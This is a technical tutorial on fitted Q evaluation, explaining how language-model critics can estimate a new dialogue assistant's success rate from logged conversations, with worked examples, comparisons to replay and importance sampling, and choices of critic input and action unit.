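# Fitted Q evaluation of dialogue policies with language-model critics

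## Estimating a dialogue policy's value from logged conversations

Fitted Q evaluation is a reinforcement learning technique that estimates how well one decision-making policy would perform, using records of what a different policy did. For dialogue systems, the records are logged conversations, and the estimate comes from a *critic*, a model trained to predict how much reward the rest of a conversation will bring, given the conversation so far and a possible next reply. In recent work, the critic is often a language model.

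A retailer might have logs of 10,000 conversations between customers and its customer-service assistant. At the end of each one, the customer marked the problem as solved or unsolved, and 62% marked it solved. The retailer's engineers now have a second assistant, which asks more questions before it proposes anything, and they want to know its success rate before customers use it. They could measure this in a live trial, but that would expose customers to an assistant that may be worse. Paid testers are slow and have no refund of their own at stake. The logs cost nothing extra, but they contain none of the new assistant's replies.

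The 62% therefore describes only the old assistant. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the same problem for language-model agents and calls a direct average over the logs a severely biased estimate for a different model, because the two models produce different conversations. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call such questions counterfactual because they concern what would have happened under a course of action the data do not show.

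### The conversation as a decision process

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and rewards. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, model dialogue this way. The state $s_t$ at turn $t$ is everything said so far, including the user's latest message, and the action $a_t$ is the system's whole reply. The user is the environment. Adding the reply and the user's response to $s_t$ gives $s_{t+1}$, so uncertainty about the transition is uncertainty about how people will answer. The reward $r_t$ is zero at every turn except the last, when it is a score between 0 and 1 for the whole conversation. For the retailer, this score is 1 if the customer marked the problem solved and 0 otherwise. The session ends after $T$ turns, where $T$ varies between conversations,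 and there is no reward after that.

A policy assigns probabilities to replies, given a state. The *behaviour policy*, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$, is whatever wrote the replies in the logs: one assistant, a mixture of several versions, or human staff. The *target policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the new one. Its *policy value* is the expected total reward of a conversation in which it writes the replies and users answer:

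$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=1$, a solved problem counts the same at any turn, so $J(\pi)$ is the success rate the engineers wanted. With $\gamma=0.9$, a success at turn ten counts only $0.9^9\approx0.39$, so $J(\pi)$ depends on speed as well as success and is no longer a success rate.

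Two further quantities describe what remains of a conversation once it is under way. The state-value function is the expected remaining reward from a state onwards, with the target policy writing every reply:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k \,\middle|\, s_t=s\right]$$

The *Q-function* fixes the next reply as well, whichever policy it came from, and leaves the rest to the target policy:

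$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k \,\middle|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

Suppose a customer has just asked for a refund, and $\gamma=1$. If the target policy wrote every later reply, asking for the order number now would solve the problem 90% of the time, and pasting a link to the returns page would solve it 40% of the time. Those two probabilities are Q-values. If the target policy asks for the order number with probability 0.8 and pastes the link with probability 0.2, the value of the state is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80$. Averaging state values over the opening messages that customers send gives $J(\pi)$, so someone with the correct Q-function for the target policy could evaluate it without a live conversation.

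A Markov decision process requires the state to contain everything relevant to what comes next, but a transcript leaves out the user's actual goal, patience and knowledge. A conversation is therefore, strictly, a *partially observed* process, since the true state includes the user's mind and the assistant sees only the words. Levine and colleagues also define this case, in which a policy may act on the whole history of observations, much as a language model does when it reads a transcript.

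Treating the transcript as the state still works, but each value is then an average over the people who could have produced that transcript. If two customers write that a parcel has not arrived, and one wants a refund while the other wants the parcel, they share one state and one predicted value until their answers to a question reveal the difference. The average applies to the new assistant only if it serves a similar mix of customers and the behaviour policy had no information about them beyond the transcript. For example, human staff who could see account notes might have offered refunds mainly to customers they knew were entitled to them. Refund offers would then look more successful in the logs than they would be from an assistant without the notes.

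A critic can sometimes use information that the policy lacks. In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) gave their critic the user's goal as an input, which is safe because the critic is not used in the conversation itself.

### Replaying the logged user

Feeding the logged user messages to a new assistant one after another, letting it write its own replies, and scoring the result is an unreliable way to estimate its value, because the users were responding to a different assistant's replies.

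Lubis and colleagues give an example from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person played a booking system and another a customer. In the log, the human operator proposes a hotel and asks how it sounds. The policy under test, LAVA_kl, instead says at that point that it has booked the room and gives a reference number. In the next logged message, the customer says that this sounds perfect and asks for a reservation and a reference number, which makes sense after the operator's proposal but is odd after a completed booking. The standard scoring rule still counts this mix of policy responses and logged customer messages as a successful dialogue, because every piece of information the customer requested appears somewhere in it.

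LAVA_kl reached a success rate of 94.80% on the replayed corpus, above the human operators' 82.30%, but only 63.25% in 400 conversations with paid users. AuGPT, a system built on the language model GPT-2, rose from 67.20% on the corpus to 90.75% with people, so the replay ranked the two systems in the wrong order. Factors other than mismatched context probably contributed. LAVA_kl had been trained to maximise the corpus score, and in live use it also depended on a separate component for tracking the customer's requests, which got the complete set right only 52.26% of the time.

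Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, isolated the effect of the borrowed user turns more cleanly, though with simulated users. They let pairs of models each hold their own conversation on the same scenario and kept the cases where one model passed and the other failed. When they gave the failing model the user turns from the passing model's conversation, its verdict changed to a pass in 45.8% of cases. When they gave the passing model the user turns from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% of passes became failures. When a model received user turns from its own earlier run, the verdict changed in only 3.6% of cases. These percentages should not be taken as rates for conversations at large, because the scenarios were selected for having split verdicts. In a separate comparison on 200 matched cases, the overall pass rate was nearly the same under replay (35.0%) as with a responsive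 simulated user (36.5%), so a check on the average alone could miss the problem.

This matters more when users respond closely to what the assistant has just done. *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of user simulation for systems that run tools, found explicit error signals from users in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. A user's complaint about a wrong file, for example, would make no sense if the assistant had produced the right one.

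One repair is to keep the logged history intact, including the old replies, and have the new assistant generate only the next reply, so that the context stays coherent. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with function calls, uses this method and reports that the reference replies in the history can serve as examples for the model under test and inflate its scores at later turns. Whichever history is used, the log contains no user response to the new reply, and therefore no outcome. It also contains only the states that the behaviour policy reached. If the new assistant had asked for the order number at turn two, the customer might never have become confused at turn six. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, uses this limitation to distinguish static from interactive evaluation, since the model's response on a fixed transcript has no influence on the turns that follow.

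### Reweighting whole conversations

Importance sampling avoids the mismatch by leaving each logged conversation as it is and changing how much it counts. A conversation that the target policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy did gets a larger weight. The probabilities of the user's responses are the same under both policies and cancel, so that only the reply probabilities remain:

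$$\hat{J}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)G^i$$

Here $n$ is the number of conversations and $G^i$ is the total reward of conversation $i$. The estimate is correct on average if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and it has some chance of giving any reply that the target policy might give, but its weakness is that it relies on a product of probability ratios.

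Suppose that at every turn the old assistant gives a short or a detailed reply with equal probability, and that the new assistant always gives a detailed one. The ratio for a turn is 2 if the logged reply was detailed and 0 if it was short. A ten-turn conversation therefore has a weight of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ if all ten replies were detailed, and zero otherwise. On average, only one conversation in 1,024 has a nonzero weight, so the estimate would depend entirely on about ten of the retailer's 10,000 logs. If the new assistant's true success rate were 70%, the standard error would be about 27 percentage points, compared with roughly half a point for 10,000 live conversations. With twenty turns, the nonzero weight is over a million, and there is about a 99% chance that every log has a weight of zero, which makes the estimate zero.

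The problem is worse for free text because the probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, the word pieces that a language model generates one at a time. If each token in a 50-token reply is 10% more probable under the target policy than under the logging policy, the ratio for that reply alone is about 117.

The denominator of each ratio is the behaviour policy's probability of the logged action. Behaviour policies are often unknown, as Jiang and colleagues point out, and estimating one means modelling human staff or a complex dialogue system. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used classifiers to reconstruct the logging probabilities for a coach that chose a tool and a style at each turn. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for styles. Such errors also multiply across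 turns, so a ratio that is 10% too high at each of ten turns makes the final weight 2.6 times too large. The health-coaching paper, which had a pilot of 23 sessions, treated each turn as a separate decision and did not claim an unbiased value over a long conversation. This approach avoids multiplying the ratios, but it does not estimate the value of a whole conversation, which the retailer needs.

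Gentler forms of weighting offer limited help. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the variance but adds some bias, and *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of logs needed to shrink the error by a constant factor can still grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of decisions. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to its own turn. If the only reward comes at the end, as it does for the retailer, this gives the same estimate as ordinary importance sampling. Even with rewards along the way, its variance is not guaranteed to be lower, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*.

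Fitted Q evaluation avoids importance sampling's product of probability ratios by training a critic through repeated regression, one turn at a time. Other estimators learn how often each policy visits a state, or simulate the user. For problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives a squared error that grows exponentially with the number of steps for importance sampling, but only quadratically for fitted Q evaluation. The comparison assumes good *coverage*, meaning that the logs contain the states and replies the target policy would produce. Open-ended conversation has too many possible states and replies to list in a table, and good coverage is much harder to get.

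### Evaluating a policy, improving it, and picking replies

Critics have several uses, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Yin and colleagues distinguish offline policy evaluation, which aims to estimate a given policy's true value accurately, from offline policy learning, which aims to find a policy whose true value is close to the best attainable. An assistant can also use a critic at run time by drafting several replies and sending the one with the highest score.

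To pick the better reply, a critic only has to rank the replies correctly. Suppose two replies have true Q-values of 0.8 and 0.6, and a critic scores them 0.95 and 0.75. It always picks the better reply, but it overstates the value of a policy that always gives that reply by 0.15. Another critic might score both replies at 0.7. Its estimate is exactly right for a policy that uses each reply half the time, but it can't be used to choose between them. Choosing replies with a critic also changes the policy, because $Q^{\pi}$ assumes that $\pi$ writes the rest of the conversation, while an assistant that consults the critic at every turn follows a new policy with its own value.

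In policy learning, evaluation is usually an intermediate step. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) fits a Q-function to logged Monte Carlo returns (the total reward observed from a given turn onward), trains the policy against it, deploys the result to collect fresh conversations, and repeats. Each round evaluates the policy that generated that round's logs, so the observed returns are already that policy's returns, whereas the retailer has no returns from the new assistant.

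Fitted Q evaluation is a method for the retailer's task, estimating the value of a fixed target policy. A team that has used a critic to find a better policy still needs to estimate that policy's value. Yin and colleagues give the comparison of traders, who test a learned strategy on past data before they deploy it. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a cautious version of this sequence. The researchers scored their dialogue policies on existing data and had human raters converse with them before running a live experiment. They considered the scores from existing data especially useful for early development and tuning, but less reliable than the raters' verdicts.

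## How fitted Q evaluation works, step by step

Fitted Q evaluation rests on the Bellman equation, which links the value of one reply to the value of the next. Under the target policy, a reply is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the reply that the target policy would give next, averaged over what the user might say in between:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\right],\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

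Here $s'$ is the transcript after the user replies. The logs contain $r$ and $s'$, and the target policy can generate $a'$, so the only unknown is $Q^{\pi}$. The method starts from an arbitrary guess at $Q^{\pi}$, uses it to compute the right-hand side, trains a critic to predict the result, and repeats with the new critic.

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced fitted Q evaluation in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. They were training policies that had to respect limits, such as how often a simulated racing car could brake, and needed to check from recorded driving whether a new policy would stay within them.

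### The algorithm

Le and colleagues wrote their version for costs and for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. For rewards, and for a dialogue policy that samples its replies, the steps are:

1. Cut each logged conversation into transitions $(s,a,r,s')$: the transcript, the logged reply, the reward, and the transcript after the user's answer. Mark the last transition of each conversation as final.
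2. At every next state $s'$, have the target policy write $m$ replies, $a'_1,\dots,a'_m$. No user sees them.
3. Start with a critic $Q_0$ whose values are arbitrary, for example random or zero everywhere.
4. For each transition, compute the *Bellman target* from the previous critic: $y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\left[Q_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$, with the average score of the $m$ sampled replies in place of the expectation. For a final transition, $y=r$.
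5. Train a new critic $Q_k$ to predict $y$ from $s$ and $a$, by minimising the squared error over all transitions.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for $K$ rounds.
7. Have the target policy reply to the opening messages in the logs, score those replies with $Q_K$, and average the scores. The result is the estimate of $J(\pi)$.

Each logged user message still follows the reply that prompted it, so the method avoids the mismatch that spoils replay. It uses the target policy's replies only as text for the critic to score. It also needs no probabilities from either policy, whereas importance sampling needs them from both. However, the critic has to score replies that no user answered, and its errors on them are the method's main weakness.

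### Ten sessions, worked in full

Suppose ten customer-service sessions all open with the same message, the state $s_0$. The assistant replies twice in each, and the reward is 1 if the second reply resolves the problem and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 1.

| Opening reply | Next state | Second reply | Sessions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $s_1$ | C | 4 | 3 |
| A | $s_1$ | D | 4 | 1 |
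| B | $s_2$ | C | 2 | 1 |

Five of the ten sessions end well, so the logged average is 0.50. The target policy opens with A or B with equal probability and then always gives reply C.

The ten sessions yield twenty transitions, ten of them final. The critic starts at zero everywhere. In round one, the targets for the final transitions are the observed rewards, and the regression averages them to 0.75 for C at $s_1$, 0.25 for D at $s_1$, and 0.50 for C at $s_2$. The targets for the opening replies are still zero, because the opening turn earns no reward and the initial critic assigns zero to every next reply.

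In round two, the target for each of the eight transitions that start with A is $0+Q_1(s_1,C)=0.75$. This includes the four in which the old assistant went on to give reply D, because the target policy would have given C. The target for the two that start with B is $Q_1(s_2,C)=0.50$. A third round does not change the estimates.

| State and reply | $Q_0$ | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $Q_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
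| $s_0$, A | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $s_0$, B | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $s_1$, C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $s_1$, D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $s_2$, C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging over the target policy's opening replies gives $0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.50=0.625$. The new policy looks better than the old one because it never gives reply D.

Importance sampling gives the same answer here. If the logged frequencies serve as the behaviour policy's probabilities, a session with A and then C has a weight of $0.5/(0.8\times0.5)=1.25$, a session with B and then C has a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$, and the weighted average is $(3\times1.25+1\times2.5)/10=0.625$. The two methods give different answers when there are too many states to count and the critic has to generalise from similar ones. Generalising can help a great deal, but it doesn't add evidence. Only six of these sessions are relevant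 to the target policy, and the standard error of the 0.625 is about 21 percentage points.

The initial guess did not affect the result. If $Q_0$ had been 0.9 everywhere, round one would still have set the final turn correctly, and round two the opening turn. Each round carries the outcome back by one turn, so a conversation with six assistant turns needs at least six rounds. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) writes the undiscounted algorithm this way, setting the value after the last step to zero and working backwards to the first.

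### Why the target stays frozen

With a neural network as the critic, the regression in step 5 takes many small parameter updates. The critic appears on both sides of the squared error, once as the prediction and once inside the target, and only the prediction may change during a round:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i+\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}Q_{\bar\theta}(s'_i,a'_{ij})-Q_{\theta}(s_i,a_i)\right)^2$$

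Here $N$ is the number of transitions, $\theta$ is the parameters being trained, and $\bar\theta$ is a frozen copy of them from the end of the previous round, usually called the *target network*. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) gives the loss in this form, but with an expectation instead of a sample average.

Training both sides of the Bellman equation at once, to find the critic that satisfies it most closely, gives wrong values when the user's response is uncertain. Suppose a reply leads half the time to a state where the problem always gets solved, and half the time to one where it never does. The correct values of those two states are 1 and 0, and the reply is worth 0.5. Training both sides can lower the total error by moving the two later values towards 0.5, because that brings them closer to the value of the reply. If every transition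 counts equally, the error is lowest when they are 0.75 and 0.25. Any other reply that leads mainly to one of those states then gets a wrong value too. With a frozen target, the later values are fitted only to their own outcomes, so they settle at 1 and 0.

An unbiased version of the direct approach would need two independent next states for the same state and action, which is known as the *double-sampling* problem. In dialogue, this means two independent user responses to the same reply in the same transcript, but a log normally has only one. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) note in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* that methods like fitted Q evaluation avoid double sampling but can be unstable when a function approximator learns from another policy's data.

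Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation*, showed the bias in a chain of 100 states, where each step moved right with probability 0.5 and otherwise stayed put. From 100,000 transitions, direct minimisation gave heavily biased values. Fitted Q evaluation matched the true values, but only after many rounds, because values moved back along the chain one step at a time. However, in the harder benchmark tasks, where the target policy was very different from the one that produced the data, direct minimisation was competitive and more stable.

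Most implementations refresh the frozen copy before the regression has converged. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, call this partially fitted policy evaluation. Refreshing the copy after every update gives ordinary temporal-difference learning, which can diverge on another policy's data, while waiting until the regression has converged gives the full algorithm of Le and colleagues. Fellows and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, a well-chosen interval between these two extremes guarantees convergence even in settings where temporal-difference learning diverges. The estimates can still converge to a wrong value.

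The refresh interval also determines the number of rounds. *DT²* (2026), a study that used fitted Q evaluation to rank control policies for simulated robots and other physical systems, made 200 passes over the data and refreshed the copy every five, giving 40 rounds. That would be ample for a support conversation of six or ten turns. Three refreshes would be too few, however low the training error, because the outcomes of longer conversations would not yet have reached the value estimate for the opening turn.

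### How many replies to sample

When there are only a few possible actions, one can compute the expectation in the Bellman target without sampling, by scoring every action and weighting each score by the policy's probability of choosing it. The racing car of Le and colleagues, for example, had twelve possible actions. A language model has far too many possible replies to list, so one has to estimate the expectation by averaging the scores of a sample of replies.

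One sampled reply per next state is enough to make the target correct on average, and Chen and colleagues define fitted Q evaluation with a single sampled action. Least-squares regression predicts the mean of its targets, so sampling noise averages out over many similar transitions. Averaging more replies makes each target less noisy. In the earlier refund example, where the two possible replies are worth 0.9 and 0.4, the target from one sampled reply has a standard deviation of 0.20. Averaging four replies reduces it to 0.10, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 0.035.

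However, sampling more replies does not reduce the noise from customers, who may answer the same logged reply in different ways. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.30, the total is 0.36 with one sampled reply, 0.32 with four and 0.30 with 32, so most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. *DT²* used 32 samples, but its actions were short lists of numbers and its critic was a small network, so each extra sample took very little compute. *Robust Critics* (2026), which puts a critic on a language model to score hypotheses about what a user intends, also approximates the expectation with a set of candidates sampled at the next turn.

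Using several replies per state still has an advantage in dialogue. Almost every transcript is unique, so a large critic can memorise a target based on one lucky or unlucky reply instead of averaging across similar transcripts. Drawing fresh replies on every pass would prevent this but would require generating text throughout training. Storing four to eight replies per state is a reasonable compromise, and repeating the fit with a second set shows how much the estimate depends on which replies were drawn. One reply per state is enough if the assistant always gives the same reply to the same transcript.

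### Three other regression targets

The critic estimates the target policy's value only because the Bellman target contains the target policy's next reply. Other targets, fitted to the same logs with the same network, estimate other things. In the ten sessions, they give these results:

| Method | Regression target | Value of A at $s_0$ | Value of B at $s_0$ | Estimate at $s_0$ | Whose value it is |
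|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | $r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')]$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | The target policy's |
| Fitted Q iteration | $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | The best policy's |
| SARSA | $r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{logged}})$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The behaviour policy's |
| Monte Carlo regression | Observed return $G$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The behaviour policy's |

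**Fitted Q iteration** learns a policy, and its target uses the highest-valued next reply. (Le and colleagues work with costs, so they use the lowest.) Its estimate of 0.75 is the value of always opening with A and continuing with C, the best course in the logs. The two opening replies have the same values as under fitted Q evaluation only because this target policy always chooses the best second reply. Another target policy might also open with A or B equally often but, after A, give C or D with equal probability. Its value would be $0.5\times0.50+0.5\times0.50=0.50$, but a critic from fitted Q iteration, averaged over that policy's opening replies, would still give 0.625.

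A dialogue system can't compute a maximum over every possible reply, so it would take the maximum over a few sampled ones. With eight replies sampled from the target policy, the estimate is for an assistant that uses the critic to choose among eight drafts at every turn. The maximum also favours replies whose scores are too high by mistake. Using the maximum instead of the average is an easy mistake to make, because the code differs by only one word.

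**SARSA** is named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. It takes the next action from the log. After opening reply A, the old assistant gave C four times and D four times, so the value of A is the average of 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.50. Averaging the values of the opening replies, weighted by their frequencies in the log, also gives 0.50, which is the success rate the retailer could have calculated directly from the logs.

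**Monte Carlo regression** trains the critic on the observed return, which is the total reward each session went on to earn, and doesn't use the next value. Four of the eight sessions that opened with A ended well, which again gives 0.50. *YIELD* (2026), a dataset and framework for agents that draw information out of people in conversation, trains a value function this way, using a small output layer on a language model's internal representations. This critic predicts how conversations go when the original speakers continue them, which is why Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out observed returns as a score for a new policy.

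SARSA and Monte Carlo regression agree exactly when the critic is a table and the state is the full transcript, because every session that reaches a given transcript took the same path. With a neural critic they can differ. SARSA's targets are less noisy than Monte Carlo's zeros and ones, but they include the previous critic's errors, which Monte Carlo targets do not.

Fitting either of these critics to the logs and then averaging its scores over the *new* assistant's opening replies estimates the value of a hybrid policy, in which the new assistant writes the first reply and the old one writes everything after it. In the ten sessions, the hybrid scores 0.50. This excludes the new policy's benefit, all of which comes from the second turn.

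### A separate critic for each policy

Every value the critic learns depends on the target policy's future replies, so a critic fitted for one policy is wrong for another. If the new assistant gave D instead of C at $s_1$, the value of opening with A would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, even with the same logs, state and opening reply. This also applies to critics that write text instead of a number. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains a language model to summarise how the rest of an interaction will go under one particular policy.

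One exception is that two assistants that differ only in their first reply can share a critic, because $Q^{\pi}$ at the opening turn depends only on what the policy does afterwards. For example, the critic already fitted for the 50–50 policy also gives the value of the policy that always opens with A and then gives C, which is 0.75. A team comparing several greetings for the same assistant therefore needs only one fit, provided the assistant behaves identically from the second turn on, given the same transcript.

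Any other change requires a new fit. The evaluator described in *Off-Policy Evaluation*, a documentation page for the open-source reinforcement learning library d3rlpy, takes a single trained algorithm as input, and the page's example fits the evaluator for 100,000 training steps. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies for each simulated control task and ran fitted Q evaluation once for each policy to compare them. Each policy already had a critic from its own training, but the refitted critics gave more accurate values.

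Repeating the fit hundreds of times is feasible with the small networks common in control tasks. It takes much more computation with language models, because both the policy and the critic may have billions of parameters. Suppose the retailer's 10,000 conversations have six assistant turns each. That gives 60,000 transitions, 50,000 of which have a next state that needs replies. With eight replies for each of these states and eight for each opening message, the new assistant writes 480,000 replies. It writes them only once, because the policy doesn't change between rounds. The critic does change, so it has to score the 400,000 next-state replies again in every round. Six rounds require up to 2.4 million scores and at least 360,000 training examples. Evaluating ten candidate assistants takes ten times as many replies, scores and training examples.

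Freezing the language model avoids most of this computation. *Robust Critics* trains only a linear layer on top of a frozen model, so the critic's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last hidden layer. The retailer could compute those numbers once for each logged reply and reuse them for every candidate assistant. Each of the new assistant's replies would need one pass through the model, and because the score is linear, the retailer could average the vectors for the eight replies at each next state and keep only the average. Every later round would then be a linear regression, which takes seconds or minutes. The estimate will be poor, however, if the frozen model's representations do not already contain the information that predicts the outcome.

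The algorithm allows any initial guess, so another possible way to reduce the work is to start from the critic of an earlier version of the assistant. It still needs as many rounds as there are turns in the conversation. With fewer rounds, the values at the start of a long conversation, which make up the estimate, would partly describe the earlier version.

In a simulated sepsis-treatment task, Tang and Wiens found that fitted Q evaluation ranked policies better than the other three methods they tried, but required a lot of computation. They therefore propose discarding weak candidates with a less accurate method that needs less computation, and then using fitted Q evaluation on the rest. Weighted importance sampling takes little computation in their setting because the same model of the behaviour policy can be used for every candidate. For free-text replies, its weights would be too unstable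 even for initial screening, so the retailer would need another quick method, such as having staff rate a few hundred sample replies from each assistant.

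## Building the critic: conversational state, unit of action and architecture

Fitted Q evaluation works with any model that turns a conversation and a reply into a number. Engineers have to choose what the model reads, how much text counts as one action, and how the network produces the number. Each choice can change the estimate, even when the logs and the target policy stay the same.

### What the critic reads

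The critic can take as input the whole transcript, only the last few turns, or a sentence embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers that a frozen language model computes from the text. It can also use a *belief state*, a structured record of what the user has asked for so far. Lubis and colleagues encode the words of the user's message with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Their critic joins the result to a belief state of zeros and ones and to the user's goal.

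Shorter inputs are easier to learn from, but they can leave out something that affects the outcome. Suppose that in the ten sessions from the earlier example, the customer writes "OK, what next?" after either opening reply, and the critic reads only that message, so it can't distinguish $s_1$ from $s_2$. Reply C followed A four times, with three successes, and followed B twice, with one success, so the critic values C at 4/6, or 0.67. It then assigns that value to both opening replies, and the estimate for the new assistant becomes 0.67 instead of 0.625. The estimate is too high because A came before C twice as often as B did in the logs, while the new assistant opens with each equally often. The critic also gives the same value to always opening with A and always opening with B, although the values from the full transcripts are 0.75 and 0.50. Collecting more logs from the old assistant would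 not correct these errors.

Monte Carlo regression would still value the opening replies correctly for the old assistant, because it takes each outcome directly from the session. Fitted Q evaluation instead passes the outcome back through the later states, so information missing at turn two distorts the estimate at turn one.

Tool results and time limits are easy to leave out of the critic's input. If an assistant checks an order's delivery status before it replies, the input should include the result of that check as well as the visible conversation. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the turn number and any remaining budget of turns or tokens in the state. If the retailer's chat closes after ten replies, a critic whose input covers only the last two turns can't distinguish a customer at turn three from one at turn nine,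 who has almost run out of turns. Whatever the critic's input, the target policy should still receive its usual full input when it generates replies for the Bellman target.

Where a dataset does not record the user's goal, Lubis and colleagues suggest deriving it from the dialogue state. This can leak the outcome, because a customer who gave up at turn two leaves a shorter list of requests than one who stayed. The derived goal therefore partly reflects how the session went with the old assistant.

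The choice of encoder also affects comparisons between assistants. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* evaluated its models on existing data with an estimator that used a recurrent behaviour policy for the recurrent models and a transformer one for the transformer models, so differences between the two groups partly reflect the set-up. The researchers could not apply this estimator to their end-to-end model. A retailer comparing several assistants should use the same inputs and the same type of critic for each.

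### Long histories almost never repeat

Many customers open with the same question, but by the third reply nearly every one of the retailer's 10,000 transcripts is unique. For a unique transcript, the logs contain only one reply and the customer's response to it. If the new assistant would write a different reply, no logged session shows what would follow. A table of values would have no entry for that reply, so the critic has to estimate its value by generalising from conversations it treats as similar. The critic has to estimate almost every value after the opening turn this way.

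The state representation largely determines which conversations count as similar. A belief state with ten yes-or-no entries has 1,024 possible values, so the retailer's 60,000 transitions would supply about 59 examples of each on average. That is enough for a fairly stable average, but the belief state groups patient customers with angry ones. A frozen embedding retains more of the text, but "I want my refund" and "I got my refund" may have similar embeddings even though only the first customer still has a problem.

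Training the whole language model on full transcripts lets the critic learn such differences but also increases the risk of memorisation, because the 60,000 transitions contain only 10,000 outcomes. To check for memorisation, the retailer should hold out whole conversations, because any turns left in the training set would reveal the outcome.

### Four units of action

An action can be a reply's category, a vector that represents the reply's content, its full text, or a single token. The table compares these options for a session with six assistant replies of 50 tokens each and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

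| Unit of action | Possible actions | Bellman steps per session | Average over the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue act | About 5 to 11 | 6 | Exact weighted sum |
| Latent vector | Infinitely many, if continuous | 6 | One score for a deterministic policy, otherwise samples |
| Whole reply | About $10^{235}$ | 6 | Sampled replies |
| Token | 50,000 | 300 | Exact weighted sum over the next token |

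**Dialogue acts** are categories such as a question or an offer. *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used eight acts for emotional support, five for tutoring and eleven for price bargaining. Its system chose an act, and a language model turned it into a sentence. With so few acts, the Bellman target can be computed without sampling.

The resulting value is an average over the wordings in the logs. If both of the retailer's assistants ask for an order number but the new one asks rudely, the critic gives both requests the same score. Dialogue acts are therefore suited to comparing strategies that share a text generator. They also require labels, which take considerable work to produce, as Lubis and colleagues point out.

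**Latent vectors** are lists of numbers that a network learns as a compressed form of a reply. Lubis and colleagues train one network to compress replies and another to turn the vectors back into words. If a policy always chooses the same vector in the same state, the critic needs to compute only one score per next state. Replies that compress to the same vector get the same value, so the evaluation cannot reflect any difference lost in compression. With an additional encoder, the critic can also take ordinary text, so it can evaluate systems that do not use latent vectors.

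**Whole replies** preserve the wording, but the critic can score only a sample of them. Instead of averaging the sampled scores directly, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train a second network, $V$, to predict their average:

$$L_Q=\left(Q_\theta(s,a)-r-\gamma V_{\bar\psi}(s')\right)^2,\qquad L_V=\left(V_\psi(s)-Q_{\bar\theta}(s,\tilde a)\right)^2,\quad \tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)$$

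Here $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the two networks, and the bars mark delayed copies. The reply $a$ comes from the log, and $\tilde a$ is sampled from the target policy. ArCHer updates its policy during training, but if the policy is held fixed, the two regressions are a form of fitted Q evaluation. The $V$-network can average over similar transcripts, so each one needs fewer sampled replies, but the network's errors also enter the Bellman target.

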